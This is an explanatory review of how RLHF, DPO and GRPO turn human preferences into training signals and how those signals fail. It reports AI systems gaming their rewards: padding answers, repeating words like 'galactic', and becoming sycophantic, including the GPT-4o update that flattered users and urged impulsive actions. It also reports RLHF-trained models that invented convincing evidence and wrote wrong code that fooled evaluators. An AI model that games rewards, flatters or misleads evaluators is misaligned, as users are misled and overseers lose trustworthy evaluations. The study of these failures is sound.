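# Reward hacking, unreliable self-judgement and the search for annotation-free alignment signals

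## How human preferences become a training signal

Aligning a language model means bringing its answers closer to what people want. Developers do this after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. Prediction alone does not make a model follow instructions well, and for most requests nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore need a training signal, a number that is higher for better responses. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

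In their December 2025 preprint *SR-GRPO*, Tang and Yang argue that the common sources of this signal are all flawed. Human annotations are scarce and subjective. Reward models are open to reward hacking, where training raises the score while the quality people wanted stagnates or falls. Self-judgement, where a language model is prompted to score or compare its own responses, needs no annotators, but its judgements are biased and change with the wording of the prompt. Automatic checks against known outcomes are available only for some tasks. Tang and Yang propose a signal that needs none of these sources and is computed from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it produces internally while processing text.

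A score that involves no annotator is still a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the desired quality, and training may exploit any proxy. Flaws in the old signals are therefore not enough to justify a new one, and experiments are needed to show whether the new signals work better. To compare them, it helps to first understand what the standard pipeline does and where people take part in it.

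### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did most of the human work. They wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the models' responses to a larger set of about 33,000 prompts.

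Each ranking covered between four and nine responses, whereas annotators in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used an earlier version of the method, only picked the best of four. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so an annotator who read one prompt could produce between six and thirty-six comparisons. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping every pair from a prompt together in one training step solved the problem. Even so, the method needs many labels. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons just for summarising Reddit posts.

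The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The researchers remove its last layer, which would normally choose the next token, and put in a layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and a response. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

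Suppose the reward model scores summary a at 1.5 and summary b at 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose a 73% of the time. The training loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, if the annotator chooses a, and −log(0.27), or about 1.31, if the annotator chooses b. Training repeats this over the whole dataset, raising the score of each preferred response and lowering the score of the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the prediction was most wrong.

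The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 predict the same choices as scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. Both OpenAI teams shifted their scores after training so that human-written responses averaged zero. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer a and 27 prefer b, the reward model can represent this only as a gap of 1 on that scale and cannot record that the 27 wanted something else.

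### Maximum reward, limited drift

In the last stage people drop out of the loop. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The language model in training, which is the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

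where x is the prompt and y the response. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's output distribution diverges from that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log(policy probability / reference probability), and β sets its weight.

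Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the objective in this form, because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

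The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

optimal policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the earlier summaries a and b are the only possible responses, and the reference model produces a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8. The optimal policy then produces a about 40% of the time with β = 1, about 65% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

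Under this formula, a response to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, so the optimum only redistributes probability among responses the model could already produce. The formula also amplifies errors in r as much as real differences in quality. If the reward model overrates a response by one point and β is 0.1, the response's odds against an accurately scored rival rise by a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000. The formula works the same way whether r comes from annotators, a judge or a statistic of hidden states.

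Nobody can compute this optimum directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning therefore approaches the optimum by sampling.

### Preferences without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round Z(x) that also removes the reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

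The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a prediction of the annotator's choice in terms of the policy's own probabilities. In the two-summary example with β = 1, the log ratios for a and b come to about 0.7 and −0.3, and their difference is the original reward gap of 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy straight on the pairs, with the loss

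−log sigmoid(β log[policy(y_w) / reference(y_w)] − β log[policy(y_l) / reference(y_l)]),

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the one the annotator turned down. The method requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

DPO still requires someone to decide which response is y_w, the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues' first step is to sample two completions for each prompt and label them with human preferences. They note that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets, but another team had to collect those labels earlier. Tang and Yang also count DPO among the methods that still depend on annotation.

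### Rewards relative to a group

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so a reward that a program computes for each new response calls for a different algorithm. Tang and Yang use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual and expected rewards. GRPO drops that network. Instead, the policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, for each prompt, and their mean reward serves as the expected reward. A rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

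If four rollouts receive rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. The second response's reward is positive but equal to the mean, so it doesn't push that response's probability in either direction. These figures divide the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three is also common and gives 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on. In the simplest version, every token of a response receives the same advantage.

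Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0 yield the same four advantages as rewards ten times as large. A score that barely separates good responses from bad therefore pushes the policy as hard as one that separates them widely. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal. The rescaling also means that β in a GRPO run is not directly comparable to β in the closed-form optimum. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question and β = 0.04, while Tang and Yang used 8 rollouts and β = 0.01.

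In the DeepSeekMath experiments, the model's majority answer over several attempts was right more often after GRPO, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. The researchers concluded that training had made correct answers more likely among those the model already gave, and had not added to its fundamental capabilities. They suspected this was partly because they had trained only on questions from the earlier instruction-tuning stage.

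### Testing a score before training on it

A score can also be used without any training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights do not change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from its ordinary output. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence between the two distributions as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. The divergence grows slowly with N, so Best-of-N optimizes the score rather mildly.

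Checking whether the score agrees with known preferences takes even less work. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 trios of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, covering ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. In the coding part, the preferred response is a correct program and the rejected one contains a bug; in part of the safety set, the preferred response is a refusal. A score passes an item if it is higher for the preferred response, and guessing gets 50%. Because the test needs only two numbers to compare, it works for reward models, for the implicit rewards of DPO models and for statistics that no annotator influenced. Tang and Yang rely on it for their first evidence.

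It is unclear how much a good RewardBench score proves. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that the best models already scored above 95% and that the data contains clues to the preferred answer, such as mathematics items in which the preferred answer is in a box and the rejected one follows a different marker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a worse outcome after RLHF.

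*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its sections pair each preferred response with three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with results in Best-of-N sampling, but they predicted the results of PPO training poorly. Decent and good reward models led to much the same result, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues describe accuracy on such benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. The same caution seems right for annotation-free scores, because a benchmark's responses are fixed, whereas training pushes the policy towards new responses that score well.

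### What "annotation-free" leaves in

An annotation-free signal is a training signal that needs no human label for the individual example. Some papers claim more, such as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which describes proxy rewards "derived without relying on human efforts". Few methods would meet that description literally, because people usually write the prompts. Training on unlabelled prompts is also not new. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage did it too, but its signal still came from human judgements, because the reward model had already been trained on human labels.

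People may also write tests, or principles for a model to apply when it compares responses, with one text replacing thousands of labels. Verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of correctness, can still depend on labels for individual examples. *CPMobius* (2026) describes such rewards as needing no human feedback, but the most common form compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which is a label if a person supplied it. The same paper describes an annotation-free variant that replaces the reference answer with the answer most rollouts agree on. *DE-Venus* (2026) distinguishes such made-up targets from intrinsic rewards that involve no target. A test suite for a programming problem falls somewhere between a label and a general rule, because it accepts any program that passes, but someone may have had to write it for that one problem.

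The least visible human contribution is in the starting model. Tang and Yang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without preference labels in either the prompts or the reward calculation. But an instruction-tuned model may have learned from preference pairs before researchers download it. DPO shows how the influence of those pairs can persist, because after DPO training the log ratio between the tuned model and its reference is itself a reward function fitted to annotators' choices. A score computed from such a model's probabilities or hidden states needs no new labels, but part of its accuracy may come from the old ones. Running the same method on a base model with no preference training would help show how much.

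## What human annotators cannot reliably judge

The preference pairs used to tune a model may still influence scores that need no new labels, so the quality of those pairs matters. Careful human labels are expensive, and annotators disagree with one another, share certain biases, and cannot check some answers in the time they have. Fixing one of these problems may leave another unsolved or make it worse.

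### The cost of careful labels

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Each reading-comprehension question took up to three minutes and paid $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Each program took up to ten minutes and paid up to $9. At those rates, judging 64,832 programs, the number of summary comparisons Stiennon and colleagues had, could take about 10,800 hours, more than five years of full-time work, and cost over $580,000.

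Even these judgements were too unreliable to serve as the correct answers, so Wen and colleagues relied on existing benchmarks for those. In these benchmarks, three to five people had answered each reading question without a time limit, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues also had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests instead.

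Ordinary crowdwork costs less, but datasets on subtle questions are still small. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) paid people £10 an hour to judge whether messages written by AI agents revealed private information that the agents should have left out. The researchers collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people. These covered 1,350 pairs of responses, about 2% of the number in the summarisation dataset.

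### When annotators disagree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same overall preference 78.1% of the time, which is slightly higher, but their conditions favoured agreement. They kept only pairs where at least two of three language-model judges agreed on which response was better, removed annotators who wrote poor explanations, and let annotators revise their choices after reading a machine-written comparison of the two responses.

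Raw agreement can also mislead, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

PrivacyAlign's annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response omitted something the task needed. But they marked only 16.5% of responses as having an omission, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.12, compared with 0.61 for overall preferences and 0.56 for whether a response leaked private information.

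Some disagreement comes from carelessness or misreading, which more annotators per item can correct. If every comparison had one right answer and annotators erred independently at the same rate, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the cost. Tamber and colleagues collected at least two annotations for each training pair and three for each test pair, and asked for more when there was no clear majority.

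Collecting more votes does not help when annotators want different things. Imagine that half of them like brief answers and half like long ones, and that the model can write a brief, a medium or a long answer. The first group picks brief over medium 73% of the time and medium over long 95% of the time. The second group picks long over medium 73% of the time and medium over brief 95% of the time. In the pooled data, medium beats brief in (27% + 95%) / 2 = 61% of comparisons, and beats long equally often. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits these numbers exactly by scoring the medium answer 0.45 higher than the other two. If the reference model writes all three equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the medium answer about 98% of the time, which may be a fair compromise but is neither group's first choice.

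Developers can model the disagreement, such as by training a separate reward for each group or predicting how votes will divide. In this example, separate rewards would recover both tastes, but developers would still have to decide which reward to use for a given user and would need enough labels from each group.

Conflicting labels also make it hard to interpret a reward model's mistakes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless models. It compared two open reward models, one trained before HH-RLHF was added to the training data and one trained after. In 26% of all pairs, the later model gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected, which the paper calls "alignment resistance". Both models disagreed with the annotator in 18% of pairs, and only the later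 one did in the other 8%. The abstract ties the 26% to pairs where a language model's labels also disagreed with the human ones, but the calculation covers the whole dataset.

The reward model had only 435 million parameters and may have been too weak to learn some distinctions, so this figure is not an error rate for annotators. But the labels are probably part of the problem. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and on 73% of pairs the marks favoured neither response. Where the marks did favour one, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. The researchers also looked at pairs themselves and often could not tell the responses apart.

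### Errors that annotators share

Majority voting works only if annotators make different mistakes. If each has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority vote among three annotators will be wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98%. High agreement would then be a sign of a shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and that quality control based on agreement will not remove it.

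Annotators share several biases that favour style over truth. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, long or sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need correction. If annotators tend to choose responses that agree with the user, a reward model trained on their preferences learns to score agreement highly.

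*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses in three preference datasets were. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses from two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In all three datasets, the two responses most often tied on agreeableness.

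Annotators are also often right to reward agreement, as when a user makes a valid factual claim. For such claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims are the worrying cases. When they concerned morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results suggest that annotators don't prefer flattery everywhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences partly reflect who votes and what they are asked to do. They also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more generally.

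A modest bias can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the closed-form optimum of RLHF. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with it with probability p. Training changes the probability of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree, m₀ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Sycophancy therefore grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

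Suppose a reference model agrees 30% of the time and annotators prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. If all agreeing responses get one score and all corrections another, the Bradley-Terry gap between the scores is about 0.41. The optimal policy then agrees 39% of the time with β = 1 and 96% with β = 0.1. Average rewards can hide the problem, because exp(r/β) weights high rewards so heavily that a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh many good corrections. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration.

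One proposal is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing preference data and rebalancing it according to the validity of users' claims. Both remedies target the shared error directly, but someone has to determine which claims are false.

OpenAI met this problem in a released product. An update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's pre-release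 checks included no test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The ratings differ from ordinary annotation because they came from the people the model was flattering. More ratings of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, since the users' approval was part of what misled the company.

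### Answers that annotators cannot check

In the GPT-4o case, testers could at least notice that something was wrong. Wen and colleagues studied tasks where a wrong answer can look right even to someone who is trying to find the error. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's choice between two answers to a question, given the model's argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

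The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments (the task-specific version) and once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes (the general version). For programming, the reward came from the automatic check with the two easiest tests. The evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models' accuracy had barely improved, if at all.

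| | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong. Evaluators of the task-specific reading model had an error rate above the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluators were no less diligent with the trained models, since those who judged reading used the full three minutes for both models and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained one. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect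 programs could still pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and dispute that description. The reward models scored arguments about a story without seeing the story. The policy saw only the opening, which in almost nine cases out of ten contained too little information to settle the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound correct. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from about 49% to above 70%. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate evaluators who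 have no time to read it.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained only one of the three models. Their result makes it doubtful that RLHF with adequate information would mislead people as much. It does not affect the finding that evaluators were wrong on 31% to 43% of answers before RLHF. Labels collected under such conditions would contain many errors regardless of later training. A larger panel under the same time limit could correct some individual slips, but it would not help with a flaw that few evaluators can find.

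### Using annotations as context

A preference label records which response an annotator chose but not why. Tamber and colleagues therefore asked for written rationales and compared two ways of turning the annotations into a reward. In the first, a language-model judge compares two new responses to a prompt, given what annotators wrote about two older responses to the same prompt. The judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy, so it cannot pass on the skills of a stronger model. In the second, a reward model trains on the preferences and leak labels from all prompts, then scores new responses without annotations as input.

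Three small models were trained with the trained reward model and, separately, with the judge. The comparison measured the share of "clean" responses, which neither leak private information nor omit what the task needs. With Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 13.3% to 18.4% with the reward model and to 28.1% with the judge. With Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, it rose from 19.1% to 26.1% and 32.6%, respectively. The judge also did better with Qwen3-4B, but by only 1.5 points. Policies trained with the reward model often avoided leaks by leaving out useful information.

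The comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping annotations in context, because the trained reward model received neither the rationales nor the omission labels. The judges that measured the final results also read human annotations, which may have favoured the policy trained in a similar way. But the annotations clearly mattered, since the policy got worse when an untrained model provided the reward without seeing them.

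Giving a judge human annotations reduces the amount of labelling needed, because a few opinions about two old responses can help it grade any number of new ones, but every training prompt still needs its own annotations. This also preserves disagreement, as the judge can read each person's reasons instead of an average, although it must still settle on one score. A careful reader may notice a shared bias in the rationales, but nothing in the method corrects it. Rationales also cannot supply facts that the annotators never had. PrivacyAlign's annotators saw the two responses but not the full records the agent had consulted, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained the missing detail. The judge had those records, and any further omissions it caught came from its own reading of them.

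## How training against a learned reward model goes wrong

Better labels alone would not make a reward model safe to train against. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and is most accurate on responses that resemble the ones in those comparisons. It scores some other responses too low and some too high. In a random sample, these errors would partly cancel out. But training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so it favours the ones that the reward model overrates. It also moves the policy towards new kinds of response, where the errors may be larger.

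Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses that score 3 then have an average quality of 1.5, and error accounts for the other half of the score. Responses that score 4 have an average quality of 2, so quality still improves, but by half as much as the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

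Quality can fall while the score rises only if the reward model's errors get worse at high scores. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen when the policy's responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to favour longer answers at any length. The policy can then keep raising its score by adding text that no longer improves the answer.

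### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of the danger. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never reduce the expected true reward.

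Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Because it ignores the kitchen, it scores some plans as equal when the owner prefers one of them, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

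This holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first earns more proxy reward (1 against 0.9), even though the second is worth more to the owner (1.9 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that randomness causes this problem in every environment they consider. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities. Then an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. Restricting the set to policies that do well on the proxy, or that act almost deterministically, does not help, because those sets also contain open sets.

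Language models sample their tokens at random, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". But they also say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists, not how much true reward is lost or how likely training is to find the pair. A pair counts even if the better policy has such a low proxy reward that training would never have reached it. The theorem may also not strictly apply to a given neural network, because a network can represent only some policies, and Skalse and colleagues did not fully work out the case of infinite policy sets that contain no open subset.

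An earlier paper claimed that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. It fails, for example, when the set has only two policies, because a proxy that prefers one of them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. Even the corrected result doesn't give developers a way to build such a proxy.

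*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. If the true reward peaks and then declines during training, this does not count as reward hacking unless it falls below the base policy's level.

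### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, in place of human labellers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using Best-of-N or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

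The labels always marked the response with the higher gold-model score as better, so they were perfectly consistent. Any harm therefore came from what the proxies failed to learn, not from errors in human labels.

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

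Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The initial policy has a gold score of zero. The fitted constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, a larger β makes the gold score stop rising sooner.

For Best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Drawing more samples makes the selected response worse on average. The gold score falls back to zero at d = 5, and *Correlated Proxies* would call the result reward hacking only beyond that point. Reaching d = 5 with Best-of-N would take about 200 billion samples, so developers are far more likely to waste effort past the peak than to end up below the starting point.

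The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7 and the return to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Sampling doesn't limit how far the policy can move, so continued training can reach that point. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same change in scores, so a KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

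Larger proxies had smaller values of β and tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, whereas four times as much new data helped substantially. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about larger policies.

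The researchers chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

### What later measurements changed

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. It found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for Best-of-N, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in quality therefore seems more certain than the exact formula.

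Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in quality is at most

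σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others. Optimisation helps as it picks from more and more of the responses that the data covers, and once those run out, a larger budget K cannot add to the guaranteed gain. The formula suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), although developers would have to estimate p.

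Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when simulated annotator noise flipped a third of the labels. The experiment only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so we don't yet know whether a trained policy would follow the same rule.

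### What gets exploited

According to *ODIN* (2024), a paper on length bias, verbosity is the most common form of reward hacking in practice, largely because annotators tend to prefer longer responses. Reward models can also favour heavy formatting. The hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark pairs a correct response with a wrong one that is more detailed or more heavily formatted. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on it. On chat questions, seven of the eight scored the correct response higher less than a third of the time, well below chance.

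Small changes in wording can also make reward models less accurate. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as by paraphrasing. The models' accuracy dropped substantially, in some cases to below chance.

Controlling for length does not remove the errors. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, about two thirds of them on law and related subjects. For those, lawyers drafted or revised good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of all test pairs, but they were far less accurate on some kinds of flaw. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time. The largest model,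 with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

Testing a reward model on fixed pairs shows where it errs, but not which errors a policy will find during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to write replies in counselling conversations and another to write short stories. Both policies started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model, and learned from reward models trained on preferences.

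The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The problem is the repetition across thousands of responses, which a reward model that scores each response separately cannot detect. An annotator comparing two responses might never notice it either, because neither word is a fault in a single response.

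The repetition spread even to text that the reward model did not score. In the story task, the policy's reasoning before its answer mentioned the prompts' source website in 1% of cases at the start of training and 59% at the end.

### Does "proxy compression" explain it?

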